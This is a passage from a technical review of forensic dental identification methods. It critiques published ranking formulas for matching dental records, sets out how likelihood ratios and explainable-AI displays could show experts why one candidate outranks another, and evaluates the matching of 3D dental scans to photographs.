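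Luck probably had only a small effect here. The last three criteria almost never decide anything, so most of those 5,040 orders are duplicates in practice. Before describing the search, the team had also argued for putting mismatches first. Still, a fair comparison with the learned models would require choosing the order on the 173 training cases alone, which would be easy to do.

The way the learned models were chosen may have favoured an easy set of cases over a good formula. The team kept the version that did best on its own part of the checking data, but the five parts were not equally hard, and all three models did best on the fourth part and worst on the third. On the third part, that round's symbolic formula gave one true record a rank that works out as last of 35. The article prints only the formula from the fourth round, so a reader cannot tell whether the other four looked similar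 or had, for example, weights with the opposite sign.

Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues also do not describe how they handle ties. If 27 candidates share the top score and one of them is right, a program could report position 1, 14 or 27. Adams and Aschheim count the records "tied with or better than" the true one, so they would report 27, and *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) defines position in the same cautious way. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues' averages of 3.91 and 1.94 cannot come from 42 whole-number positions, and the ordinary average scored 3.27 even though the Choquet integral equal to it scored 3.26. Perhaps their program broke ties at random or divided the positions among the tied candidates in some way.

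The list of 42 was also very short, and it mixed two countries. For each Israeli record, 17 of the 41 wrong candidates were Chilean. Dentists in the two countries may treat teeth differently, which would make those candidates easier to rule out. Lists in real operations are longer. A true record at position 6 of 42 has five of the 41 wrong records ahead of it. At the same rate, it would have about 300 wrong records ahead of it among the 2,464 antemortem records that Adams and colleagues used from the World Trade Center.

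Finally, the true record was always on the list. *Found a good match* (2018), on iris recognition, calls this closed-set identification, and calls it open-set when nobody knows whether the person is in the database. A closed-set test includes no searches for people missing from the database, so its cumulative match curve cannot show how often the system would propose somebody for them. Open-set tests in face recognition count a success only if the right person is high enough on the list and scores above a minimum, which the testers set according to how many false alarms they will accept. The linear formula would allow such a test, but a lexicographic order has no single score, so it would need a minimum for each criterion.

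None of the 15 rules takes account of how rare a feature is. A pair of sound incisors counts for as much as a pair of root-treated molars, although millions of people have sound incisors. In *The Use of Dental Patterns in Decedent Identification*, Aschheim and Adams (2016) describe OdontoSearch, a program that compares a pattern of missing, filled and unrestored teeth with those of 57,980 people in the United States and reports how often it occurs. They found that a few common fillings can form a rare pattern when all the teeth are considered together. These data partly answer the complaint of Bindslev and colleagues that no useful frequency data exist, but they cover only three very coarse codes and one population. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues suggest including the frequency of each change in future work.

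### Can an expert read the linear formula?

Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues call their two regressions "white-box" (interpretable) models and conclude that experts can easily interpret the equations. The pair of candidates from their article is a good test of that conclusion. The following table shows percentages as decimals, so 6.25% is 0.0625.

| Term | Weight | 30 matches, 2 mismatches | 28 matches, 4 possible |
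|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Match group | −0.2891 | −2.89 | −2.60 |
| Number of matches | 0.4594 | 13.78 | 12.86 |
| Number of mismatches | −0.8470 | −1.69 | 0 |
| Percentage of matches | 0.0214 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Percentage of possible matches | −0.1328 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Number of possible matches | 0.0544 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Percentage of mismatches | −0.9323 | −0.06 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **9.83** | **11.15** |

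The second candidate wins, as it did under the reordered criteria, and the table shows why. The two mismatches lower the first candidate's score by 1.69 points, more than the 0.92 that two additional matches add. An odontologist can follow this reasoning and dispute it. The constant is the same for every candidate, so it never affects the order.

The linear formula also handles the body with 12 filled teeth better than the reordered criteria do, because one mismatch lowers the score without outweighing everything else. The right person, with 31 matches and a charting error, scores 11.2, and the person with only sound teeth on file scores 8.6.

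Individual weights are harder to interpret. The match group has a negative weight, as if a candidate should lose points for agreeing on more teeth. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues attribute this to the group's uneven steps, since it jumps from 1 to 5 with a small change in the number of matches. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that the number of matches, the percentage of matches and the match group all measure nearly the same thing. The genetic algorithm could therefore give one of them too much weight and partly offset it with another. Only their combined effect matters, and a single weight doesn't show it.

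The combined score is usually sensible, but it can fall when agreement improves. A candidate with 32 comparable teeth, 14 matches, 18 possible matches and no mismatches scores 7.73. If one of the possible matches becomes an exact match, the match group goes from 1 to 5 and the score drops to 6.98. True records with so few exact matches may be uncommon, but they occur when the antemortem chart is old and the person has had many treatments since, which is when the expert most needs help.

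The units are a more serious problem. The article does not specify whether 6.25% goes into the formula as 0.0625 or as 6.25. For the pair above this does not matter, because with whole percentages the scores are 6.0 and 11.4 and the second candidate still wins. For other pairs it does. Suppose that one dentist's file covers only 20 teeth and all 20 match. Another candidate has a full record with 26 matches, 4 possible matches and 2 mismatches. The scores are:

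| Percentages entered as | 20 of 20 match | 26 match, 4 possible, 2 mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (0.0625) | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Whole percentages (6.25) | 9.1 | 2.9 |

The formula scores the fuller record higher when it uses fractions, despite that record's two conflicts, but puts the short, perfect record far ahead when it uses whole percentages. Two experts with the same formula and charts would therefore open different files first if one used fractions and the other used whole percentages.

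The scale of the percentages also changes how the weights should be read, because a weight's effect depends on the range of the number it multiplies. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues read the weight of −0.1328 on the percentage of possible matches as a penalty, and dismiss the weight of 0.0544 on their number as close to zero. In the table for the pair, where percentages are fractions, the second weight adds 0.22 and the penalty subtracts only 0.02, so the two criteria together raise the candidate's score. With whole percentages, the penalty is 1.66 and their reading is correct.

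### The symbolic formula

The symbolic formula is shorter, and Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues find it even simpler to interpret. It starts with the number of matches, subtracts the percentage of mismatches, divides by the number of possible matches and divides again by the percentage of mismatches.

The letters in the version above follow that verbal explanation because the article's symbols are confusing. In the linear formula, x₁ is the match group, x₅ the percentage of possible matches and x₆ their number. In the explanation of the symbolic formula, x₁ is the number of matches, x₅ the number of possible matches and x₆ the percentage of mismatches. The numbering seems to have changed between the two equations. The symbolic formula may instead number the criteria in the order the article first lists them, which fits x₁ and x₆ but would make x₅ the percentage of possible matches rather than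 their number. The choice between percentage and number matters whenever two candidates have different numbers of comparable teeth.

A bigger problem is that the formula is undefined for both candidates in the article's own example. The candidate with 30 matches and 2 mismatches has no possible matches, so the first division is by zero. The candidate with 28 matches and 4 possible matches has no mismatches, so the second division is by zero. For a perfect record, with no possible matches or mismatches, both divisions are by zero.

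Programs that evolve formulas meet zero denominators all the time. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (2017) describes the most common remedy, a "protected" division that returns some fixed number instead of an error. The number varies between programs. According to gplearn's *API reference*, that Python package returns 1 if the denominator is near zero. A division function in HeuristicLab, another package for evolving formulas, returns 0. Ordinary computer arithmetic without protection gives infinity for a positive number divided by zero. The article on dental records does not mention which convention its program used, and the choice decides who comes first:

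| Division by zero gives | Percentages as | 30 matches, 2 mismatches | 28 matches, 4 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fractions | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | whole percentages | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0 | either | 0 | 0 |
| infinity | either | infinity | infinity |

The first row puts the candidate with two mismatches ahead, the second puts the other candidate ahead, and the last two produce a tie. Returning 0 or 1 would also give a perfect record an absurdly low score, since a record with 30 matches, one possible match and one mismatch scores at least 8.6. The good test results suggest that the team's program handled zeros in a reasonable way, but an expert who has only the formula cannot reproduce it.

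Where no denominator is zero, odontologists can at least check the formula against what they believe. With those 30 matches, one possible match and one mismatch, and percentages written as fractions, the score is 959. It falls to 463.5 if one match becomes a second possible match, and to 463.0 if it becomes a second mismatch. A filling that a dentist could have placed last year thus lowers a candidate's score almost exactly as much as a filled tooth that has become sound again. With whole percentages the scores are 4.1 and 3.6, which is not much better. Few odontologists would accept this, since the comparison depends on distinguishing the two. They can object because they can see the formula, whereas a neural network might contain the same mistake and it would take many trial cases to find out.

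### What a usable formula includes

Of the rules that clearly improved on Adams and Aschheim's order, only the reordered criteria can be used directly from the published article. They need no units or weights, work with zeros, and achieve about nine tenths of the network's improvement. They are vulnerable to charting errors, but an expert can guard against these by looking separately at candidates with one mismatch and a very high percentage of matches.

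For the other rules, the publication must give the expert the equation, the name of every variable listed with its equation, and the scale on which to enter each one. The codes and lookup table must be the ones used to train the weights, because a program that counts a tooth without information as a possible match, as PlassData does, will produce different percentages from the same mouths. The publication must also explain how to treat a zero denominator, where each match group begins and ends, and how to order tied candidates. If the developers trained the formula several times, publishing all the versions would let the expert see which weights are stable.

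Developers could avoid most of these uncertainties by printing one complete example, from two odontograms through the seven criteria to the final score. The article by Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues already includes a suitable pair of candidates. If they had added the pair's scores under each formula, readers would have known the units and the variable numbering, and noticed the division by zero at once.

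## What an explanation of a ranking should show

An expert who has a complete formula and a worked example can redo the arithmetic behind a ranking. But a readable formula on its own explains only how the system scores people in general. An odontologist looking at a list of candidates also needs to know why a particular candidate got their score and why the first candidate ranks above the second.

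*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), calls a description of the whole model a *global* explanation and an account of a single output a *local* one. The weights of a regression are a global explanation, and calculating each term with the values for one case gives a local one.

In Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues' linear formula, the weight per mismatch is part of the global explanation, and the list of terms for each of their two candidates is a local one. The second candidate, with 28 matches and 4 possible matches, leads the first, with 30 matches and 2 mismatches, by 1.32 points. To find out why, the expert has to subtract the first candidate's terms from the second's. Having no mismatches adds 1.69 points to the second candidate's lead, the lower match group adds 0.29, the possible matches add 0.22 and the percentages add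 0.04, while having two fewer matches subtracts 0.92.

Subtracting one candidate's score from another's, feature by feature, gives a *contrastive explanation*, an account of why one ranks above the other. Features the two candidates share cancel out. If both are missing the same molar, that may add a lot to each score, but it doesn't affect their order.

Even showing the subtraction gives the odontologist nothing to check in the mouth, because the formula uses counts. The explanation therefore has to identify the teeth that were counted.

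An explanation should also help the expert decide which entries to recheck. A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change that would have produced a different output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would have caught the train by reaching the platform 15 minutes earlier. For a ranking, the counterfactual is the smallest change in the records that would put the second candidate first. If that change is one doubtful entry in an old chart, the odontologist should check the X-ray for that tooth first.

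### What to put in front of the expert

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles. The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), and the people who receive them understand them (*meaningful*). The reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output (*explanation accuracy*). The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough (*knowledge limits*). The report covers everything from loan applications to tornado warnings, so the principles are very general. For a dental ranking, they lead to something like this:

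| Content | What the odontologist can do with it | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Every coincidence and discrepancy, by tooth | Find it on the chart and the X-ray | Explanation |
| Whether each discrepancy is explainable, and by what event | Judge whether there was time for that event | Meaningful |
| Teeth and images with no information | See how much of the mouth the comparison covers | Knowledge limits |
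| How much each item moved the score | Dispute a weight that makes no dental sense | Explanation accuracy |
| The smallest change that would reverse the order | Recheck that entry first | Meaningful |
| A warning when the case is unlike those in the tests | Rely less on the ranking, or ignore it | Knowledge limits |

Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy. A system can rank the wrong person first and still explain correctly how it did so, and that explanation is useful because it lets the expert see the bad reason. An inaccurate explanation can do harm even when the system works well. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a face examiner who learns from an algorithm which parts of a face are useful and reaches a wrong decision because that information is inaccurate. When a score is the sum of points for individual teeth, the expert can do a simple check by confirming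 that the points add up to the score.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish between explanations that identify the attributes a system used and explanations of how it used them. PlassData's coloured teeth identify the attributes but don't show the user how each colour affected the score. Sheh and Monteath also argue that anyone investigating a system's decisions, for example after an accident with a self-driving car, needs its true reasons rather than a post-hoc explanation. In their view, those reasons include how the training data shaped the model. For a dental ranking, this would require knowing whose dental data was used to set the weights.

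This is a lot of information, but experts seem to want it. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested AI explanations on users. Experts tended to ask for more detail and to check whether the explanation was faithful to the model, while lay people preferred simple explanations. But an odontologist cannot study 32 teeth for each of 40 candidates. The display could instead let the expert choose two candidates to compare and begin with the few teeth that contribute most to the difference between them.

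Recent proposals for other forensic software add a record of how the analysis was done. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) recommends that systems for detecting fake images and recordings report which cues they weighted more heavily and how confident they are, abstain when the evidence is weak, and log every tool, version and setting. Settings can greatly affect the result. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021) describes an exercise in which laboratories analysed the same DNA mixture with the same program and obtained likelihood ratios ranging from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because of choices the analysts had made.

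Phillips and colleagues illustrate two kinds of knowledge limit with a program that names bird species. A user can give it a picture of an apple, or a picture of a bird that is too blurred to identify. For a dental system tested only on adults, a ten-year-old's mixture of milk and permanent teeth is like the apple, and a jaw fragment with three teeth is like the blurred bird. In both cases the system can still produce a ranking that looks like any other, so a warning has to appear next to the list.

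### Why counting is not enough

The hardest item in the table is how much each tooth should move the score. Odontologists long tried to settle this by counting points of agreement. Adams (2002), in *Personal Identification Based on Patterns of Missing, Filled, and Unrestored Teeth*, cites one proposal for a minimum of eight points and another for twelve. He concludes that no fixed number is useful, because some agreements are much rarer than others.

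The likelihood ratio takes rarity into account. Suppose that the comparison gives one finding per tooth, x₁ to xₙ. The ratio for all of them is

LR = P(x₁, …, xₙ | same person) / P(x₁, …, xₙ | different people).

If the findings are independent, each of the two probabilities is a product with one factor per tooth, so the whole ratio is the product of the ratios for the single teeth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

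log₁₀ LR = log₁₀ LR₁ + log₁₀ LR₂ + … + log₁₀ LRₙ

Each tooth now has its own weight in points. One point multiplies the odds by 10, and negative points count against the candidate. For a feature that appears in both records and rarely changes, the numerator of the ratio is close to 1 and the denominator is the share f of people who have the feature. Its weight is therefore about log₁₀(1/f).

Suppose that two records share a feature that only 2% of people have. The ratio is 50 and the weight is 1.70. A shared feature that 90% of people have gives a ratio of 1.11 and a weight of 0.046. Thirty such features have a total weight of 1.37, which is a combined ratio of about 24. The one rare feature therefore outweighs the thirty common ones, although a rule that counts matches would give the rare feature a score of 1 and the common ones a score of 30.

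Data from real teeth are close to these figures. Adams compiled the dental charts of 19,422 members of the US military from surveys in 1994 and 2000, leaving out wisdom teeth. A lower canine had a filling in about 2% of these people, and an upper canine had no filling in about 93%.

The same ratio gives a weight to discrepancies. If a tooth was sound in the last chart but is now filled, the numerator is the chance that a dentist filled it in the meantime, and the denominator is the share of people who have that tooth filled. Suppose the chance is a tenth of that share, which might be reasonable for a gap of a few years. The ratio is then 1/10 and the weight is −1, whichever tooth it is. An explainable discrepancy therefore usually counts against a candidate, but only moderately, and less if the last chart is old.

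### How charting errors limit a mismatch

Charts contain errors, so a filled tooth that later appears sound does not by itself exclude a candidate. Without errors, the top of the ratio would be zero for such a tooth, and that one mismatch would exclude the candidate however well the other teeth agreed. Suppose that an error makes a given filled tooth look sound in 1% of true pairs. In Adams's military sample, 43.3% of people had no filling in the lower left second molar, tooth 37. A mismatch there has a ratio of 0.01/0.433 and a weight of −1.64, which a shared filling in the lower left canine, at +1.65, would cancel out.

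The denominator of the ratio cannot exceed 1, so with an error rate of 1%, a single mismatch on any tooth cannot have a weight below −2. An expert who rules out every candidate with a mismatch is in effect assuming an error rate of zero.

Adams compared the dental records of identified service members with examiners' findings from their remains, which gives some idea of the true error rate. On average, the two agreed on 91.1% of characteristics in 64 cases from the Second World War and Korea, and on 97.7% in 48 cases from Vietnam. By far the most common disagreement was treatment in the body that the record did not mention, which is explainable. Treatment in the record but not in the body was very rare, and usually occurred because somebody had misidentified a molar or premolar. This suggests that the error rate for good records is well below the 2.3% disagreement in the Vietnam cases. That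 estimate may be too low, though, because people whose teeth were badly charted were less likely to be identified and therefore included in the comparison.

One slip can also produce two discrepancies. In the earlier example of eight teeth, the dentist may have recorded a filling in tooth 37 that was really in tooth 36. If the discrepancies are weighted separately, tooth 36 contributes −1.00 and tooth 37 contributes −1.64, for a total of −2.64. But if 1% of charts contain this slip, the pair has a ratio of about 0.01/(0.585 × 0.433) and a weight of only −1.40. Software that shows the two teeth side by side gives the odontologist a chance to notice that one slip could explain both discrepancies.

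### Where independence fails

The sum is correct only if the findings are independent, and dental findings are not. Some earlier odontologists multiplied the frequencies of dental features anyway. Adams quotes Keiser-Nielsen's claim that six features, each with a frequency of 10%, would make a person one in at least a million.

Adams tested the method by multiplying the frequencies for several patterns and then counting how many of the 19,422 people really had them:

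| Pattern | Expected if teeth were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment in any of 28 teeth | 0.004% | 12.34% |
| Fillings in all eight molars | 0.76% | 19.93% |
| Fillings in the same 15 teeth as one randomly chosen serviceman | less than 0.00001% | 0.96% |

Adding up the weights for the 15 fillings would give more than 7 points, while the true frequency supports only about 2, so the evidence would look at least 100,000 times as strong as it is.

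People who get one filling tend to get others, often in the neighbouring tooth or in the same tooth on the other side. When a first molar was decayed or filled, so was at least one of its neighbours in about 80% of cases. Adams found that about 14% of upper lateral incisors were decayed or filled. If the two sides were independent, both would be affected in 2% of people, but Adams found both affected in 9%.

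Adams solves this by looking up the frequency of the whole pattern in OdontoSearch, which doesn't require assuming that teeth are independent. This gives a better total but no breakdown by tooth. To break the total down, the expert would need each tooth's weight given the teeth already considered. The first affected lateral incisor is worth log₁₀(1/0.14), or 0.85 points. When one is affected, the other is too in 64% of cases, so the second adds only log₁₀(1/0.64), or 0.19 points.

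Which incisor gets the 0.85 depends on which comes first, and neither order is more correct. *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, resolve this by averaging each item's contribution over all possible orders. Each incisor then gets 0.52, and the total stays the same.

The reference group also has to suit the case. The lower left first molar was missing in 7.9% of Adams's military sample but in 27.8% of a civilian sample from a national health survey, probably partly because the groups differed in age. A match on that missing tooth is worth 1.10 points with the military figures and 0.56 with the civilian ones, so an explanation should name the group that supplied its frequencies.

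### What DNA software shows

DNA experts have much better frequencies. A DNA profile records which variants (*alleles*) a person has at about two dozen places in the genome (*loci*), normally two at each locus, one from each parent. Gill and colleagues explain that the standard method assumes the loci are independent, which is far more reasonable for DNA than for teeth. For a clean profile from one person, the likelihood ratio is then the product of the ratios at each locus. For example, if two alleles at a locus have frequencies of 10% and 20%, 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4% of people have both, so a match at that locus has a ratio of 25 and adds 1.40 points.

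To search a database, the software can calculate a likelihood ratio for every person in it and rank them from high to low. DNAxs, a Dutch program that Gill and colleagues describe, also lets the expert inspect the profiles behind a ratio. It draws the crime-scene profile as a bar graph with a known person's alleles underneath, so the expert can see where they agree and which alleles are missing. It also summarises the matches between many profiles in a matrix. *From understanding to justifying* attributes the acceptance of such software partly to statisticians' understanding of what every parameter in the model represents.

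Mixtures of several people's DNA are harder. Most programs need the analyst to enter the number of contributors, and a wrong number can ruin the result. In one exercise that Gill and colleagues describe, nine of 173 responses wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few. The simplest estimate is the highest number of alleles at any locus, divided by two and rounded up, so five alleles mean at least three people. This can be too low, because people share alleles and weak ones may not show up. Machine learning estimates are more accurate but come without an explanation. *Estimating the number of contributors to a DNA profile using decision trees* (2021) presents a fully transparent alternative, but its accuracy is more than about ten percentage points below that of a less readable model.

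In *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics*, Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues (2022) kept the opaque model and added an explanation. They used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and trained it on 590 laboratory profiles from one to five people and 5,000 simulated profiles. It uses 19 features of a profile, such as the total number of alleles, to estimate the number of contributors as a decimal, so 3.22 means three contributors with some leaning towards four.

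Veldhuis and colleagues combine two explanations in one figure. On the left, Shapley values show how far each feature moved the estimate up or down from the average of about 3. On the right, arrows show which features would have to change, and by how much, for the model to give a different number chosen by the expert. They describe these as answers to "why A?" and "why not B?". Shapley values alone cannot answer the second question because they compare a case with the average, not with a particular alternative. An expert using a dental ranking has little interest in the average candidate and wants to compare the first with the second.

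Many methods for finding counterfactuals change features one by one and produce impossible cases. Veldhuis and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old loan applicant with 15 years of work experience. In their DNA data, a profile with at most two alleles at each of its 23 loci cannot have 150 alleles in total. Their method starts with real or simulated profiles for which the model gives the number the expert chose. It picks one that is close to the case and differs from it in few features. It then takes the differences that matter least and resets them one by one to the case's values, stopping when another reset would change the model's answer. A competing method that altered features at random needed fewer changes, but often produced combinations that do not occur.

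Dental criteria have the same problem, since no mouth could have one more match with the same match percentage. A counterfactual for a dental ranking should change a tooth's code and then recalculate all the criteria.

Veldhuis and colleagues showed the display to eight DNA experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute and used seven of the replies. One profile came from three people, and the model estimated 3.22, which rounds to the correct number. For the model to estimate two contributors, six features would have had to be lower, most of them by a lot, and four of the seven experts stopped considering two contributors as a possibility. The other profile also came from three people, but the model estimated four. Reducing the total number of alleles from 98 to 96 was enough to change that estimate to three. The experts said they would never let a decision depend on so small a difference,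 and one pointed out that two of the 98 peaks could be artefacts. Five of the seven wrote that they had started to doubt the estimate, although only two lowered their rating of it.

The second profile is the best argument for counterfactuals in this field, because a tiny change exposed a wrong answer that the experts could not easily have questioned otherwise. The evidence is thin, however, because the team used only two profiles, both picked for the purpose, and measured the experts' trust and preferences, not whether they estimated the number correctly more often. Five of the seven experts preferred the combined display for ease of use, appeal and completeness. The experts also found many of the 19 features hard to understand, so the display did not fully satisfy the "meaningful" principle. Humphries (2024) has since calculated Shapley values for a neural network that classifies the signal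 of a DNA profile and has many more inputs.

### A display in layers

Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, propose a way to show firearm examiners a lot of evidence without overwhelming them. The raised strips inside a gun barrel leave fine parallel scratches on strips of the bullet's surface. A bullet from the Ruger pistols in their example has six of these scratched strips, so comparing two bullets means comparing 36 pairs of strips. If the same gun fired both bullets, six pairs should agree, in the same order around the bullet. A random forest scores each pair, and the software combines these scores into a single score for the two bullets.

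The display has six levels, which the examiner opens one at a time. The first is a coloured grid of scores for whole bullets. The second is a grid of the 36 scores for pairs of strips, where a true match should appear as a diagonal line of six high scores. Further levels include the scratches drawn as curves and the scans of the bullets. An examiner can therefore trace a high score for two bullets to the strips that produced it, and then to the scratches. A high score that came from only one strip would look suspicious, unless the others were damaged.

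Krishnan and Hofmann deliberately show the scores before the X-rays. They cite experiments in which people used information about uncertainty better when they had fewer other things to keep in mind. They also expect that examiners who saw the X-rays first would form their own opinion and then override the model. This second reason makes sense if the goal is to get examiners to accept the model, but it is a poor reason if their job is to check it. An odontologist who is supposed to reach an independent conclusion has good reason to look at the X-rays before the scores.

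The layers are useful in either order. A dental system could show the list of candidates, the teeth that separate two of them, the complete charts and the X-rays, and link each item to the evidence behind it.

### A sample explanation

The following table shows why candidate A ranks just above candidate B for an invented body. F means a filled tooth, V a sound tooth and N no information. The frequencies come from Adams's military sample. As before, an error makes a filled tooth look sound in 1% of true pairs, and a filling placed since the last chart lowers the score by one point.

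| Tooth | Body | A before death | B before death | Points for A | Points for B | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, lower left canine | F | F | V | +1.65 | −1.00 | Rare filling (2.2% of people); B would have had to get it since the last chart |
| 44, lower right first premolar | F | F | N | +1.06 | 0 | Uncommon filling (8.7%); nothing in B's file about this tooth |
| 36, lower left first molar | F | V | F | −1.00 | +0.23 | Common filling (58.5%); A would have had to get it since the last chart |
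| 25, upper left second premolar | V | F | V | −1.88 | +0.12 | Impossible for A unless a chart is wrong |
| 20 other teeth | same | same | same | equal | equal | No effect on the order |
| 4 upper incisors | N | V | V | 0 | 0 | Lost from the body after death |
| **Total for the teeth that differ** | | | | **−0.17** | **−0.65** | A leads by 0.48, a factor of 3 |

| Further information | |
|---|---|
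| Changes that would reverse the order | A filling in B's tooth 44 would put B ahead by 0.58. So would an error in A's chart at tooth 33, by 2.17 if that tooth was really sound. |
| Change that would strengthen it | If A's tooth 25 was really sound, A would lead by 2.48. |
| Limits | The points assume that the four teeth are independent. The frequencies come from US military personnel, and the rates of error and new fillings are assumptions. |

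Adams and Aschheim's order, the reordered criteria and the linear formula would all put B first, because both candidates have 22 matches and one possible match, but only A has a mismatch. The weights put A first because A shares two fillings with the body that are less common. Neither order deserves much confidence, since a factor of 3 is small and one missing entry could reverse the ranking.

The 20 teeth on which all the records agree do not help to choose between A and B, but they are evidence about whether either is the right person. If those teeth are all sound, many other people will match them too. The odontologist's next step is to ask B's dentist for an X-ray of tooth 44 and A's dentist for one of teeth 25 and 33.

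## Explaining matches made from images and by neural networks

A table of teeth and points requires someone to have coded each mouth first. A system that compares a photograph with a scan, or one face with another, has no such list of features, so what the expert can inspect depends on how the system works. Some programs lay one image over the other, so the expert can see the fit. Some use a neural network to extract features from the images and a simple rule to compare them. Others turn each image into a long list of numbers and compare the lists, which leaves the expert with nothing to inspect unless a separate method produces an explanation.

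### Fitting a dental scan to a photograph

Investigators often cannot get dental records for missing migrants, but they may find photographs of them smiling. *Automatic dental superimposition of 3D intraorals and 2D photographs for human identification* (Villegas-Yeguas, Abreu-Freire and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks candidates by how well a 3D scan of the front teeth fits such a photograph.

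How teeth look in a photograph depends on the camera, so the program first has to find seven numbers: three for the position of the teeth relative to the camera, three for their rotation, and the focal length. The team tried two ways of finding them.

In the landmark method, a person marks up to 30 corresponding points on the photograph and the scan, such as the corners of the teeth and the points next to the gum. The program finds the camera settings that bring the two sets of points closest together. The score is the remaining distance between the two sets in pixels (the root-mean-square error), so a lower score is better.

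In the region method, a person outlines the visible teeth in the photograph and colours the same teeth on the scan. An evolutionary algorithm then tries out camera settings to make the two areas overlap as much as possible. It measures the overlap with the *masked Dice* coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (shared area) / (tooth area in the photograph + tooth area of the projected scan)

All three areas exclude the mask, which covers places where the lips hide the teeth or the gums may have changed. If the two tooth areas have 10,000 and 10,200 pixels and share 9,700, the Dice coefficient is 19,400/20,200, or 0.96. The program subtracts this from 1 to get an error of 0.04, where 0 is a perfect fit.

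The test used photographs and scans of 142 patients of a Portuguese dental clinic, with the photographs taken one to three years before the scans. Comparing every photograph with every scan gives 142 × 142 = 20,164 comparisons.

| Method | Average rank of the right scan | 95th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 landmarks | 1.60 | 5 | 9 |
| 19 landmarks (none next to the gum) | 1.60 | 4 | 14 |
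| 14 landmarks (biting edges only) | 2.40 | 7 | 58 |
| Regions | 1.50 | 1 | 26 |

The two methods make different kinds of errors, although their average ranks of 1.6 and 1.5 are similar. The region method put the right scan first for more than 95% of the photographs, so at most seven photographs account for all of its errors, and one of them accounts for about a third. The method with 30 landmarks put the right scan first less than 75% of the time, but never ranked it lower than ninth.

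Both methods did better on shorter lists. When the team split the patients into three groups of 42 to 50, the region method ranked an average of 0.08 wrong scans ahead of the right one. With all 142 patients on one list, the average was 0.5, about six times as many for a list three times as long. The results therefore don't show how the method would do with thousands of candidates.

Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues conclude that their methods clearly outperform the comparison of dental charts, whose best average rank was 1.94 in the test of 42 coded records. But the teeth of these 142 patients had not changed noticeably between photograph and scan, and change is the main difficulty in comparing charts. The method is also less automatic than the paper's title suggests, because people placed all the landmarks and drew all the outlines. The team did not test how much the ranking changes when somebody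 else draws them.

### From a fit to a likelihood ratio

The team also converted the scores into likelihood ratios, which they describe as a first for dental comparison. They smoothed the errors of the true pairs into one curve and those of the false pairs into another. The likelihood ratio for a new error is the height of the true-pair curve at that value divided by the height of the false-pair curve.

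They judged the ratios by *Cllr*, an average penalty. The penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR) for a true pair and log₂(1 + LR) for a false pair, where LR is the ratio, and the two groups count equally. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, has a Cllr of 1. A true pair with a ratio of 100 has a penalty of 0.014, but one with a ratio of 1/100 has a penalty of 6.66, so confident errors receive a severe penalty.

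On all 142 patients, Cllr was 0.29 for the 30 landmarks and 0.23 for the regions. The team compares these with published values of 0.165 for a fingerprint system, 0.207 for a voice system and 0.104 for a face system. The dental values are probably too favourable, because the team seems to have tested the curves on the same comparisons it used to draw them.

Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues warn that errors in pixels are not comparable between photographs, since the same misfit covers more pixels in a larger image. This doesn't affect ranking, because each list uses only one photograph. But the curves combine errors from all the photographs, so a landmark ratio depends partly on image size.

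Neither kind of ratio takes account of how unusual the teeth are. An error of 0.04 gives the same ratio for a very crooked set of teeth as for a very regular one, even though far more people could match the regular set.

### What an overlay can hide

The program displays the outline of the photographed teeth in red, the outline of the projected scan in blue and their overlap in green. An odontologist can point to an edge that does not fit and say why. This is much better than a bare score, but the article includes three examples in which the wrong person's scan fits better than the right one:

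| Photograph | Error of the right scan | Error of a wrong scan | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT0230 | 7.49 pixels | 6.87 pixels (PT0040) | Some landmarks were not visible |
| PT0123 | 0.051 | 0.031 (PT0040) | The teeth have no distinctive features |
| PT0046 | 0.045 | 0.034 (PT0237) | The lower lip hides the edges of the teeth |

The same wrong scan, PT0040, is the top match twice. Some people's teeth may be so regular that they fit many photographs, and an expert who saw only the overlay for PT0040 would have no warning of this. The software could warn the expert by showing the overlays of several candidates side by side and stating how much of the teeth was visible.

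An overlay also makes every candidate look as similar as possible, because the program chooses the camera settings separately for each one. It may choose any focal length from 10 to 200 mm. A good fit means little if it requires a focal length that the camera could not have had, so the expert should see the settings too.

The score can also give little weight to what an odontologist would notice first. Suppose two tooth areas of 10,000 pixels are identical except for a chipped corner of 100 pixels. The error is then 0.005, a quarter of the difference in error between the right and wrong scans for photograph PT0123. But the chip is easy to see in the overlay and could be the best evidence in the case.

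Skull-to-face superimposition is an older, related method that has been in use for over a century. It is harder because the examiner must estimate how much soft tissue lay between the skull and the skin. In *Computer-aided craniofacial superimposition validation study*, Martos, Guerra and colleagues (2022) had five people compare 18 skulls from an uprising of 1863–1864 with photographs of 11 candidates. Only nine of the 198 possible pairs were true. The three anthropologists in the group made no errors when they claimed strong or moderate support for a conclusion, but each of them judged only three or four true pairs at those levels. When they claimed limited support, two of the three wrongly accepted about 2.4% of the false pairs.

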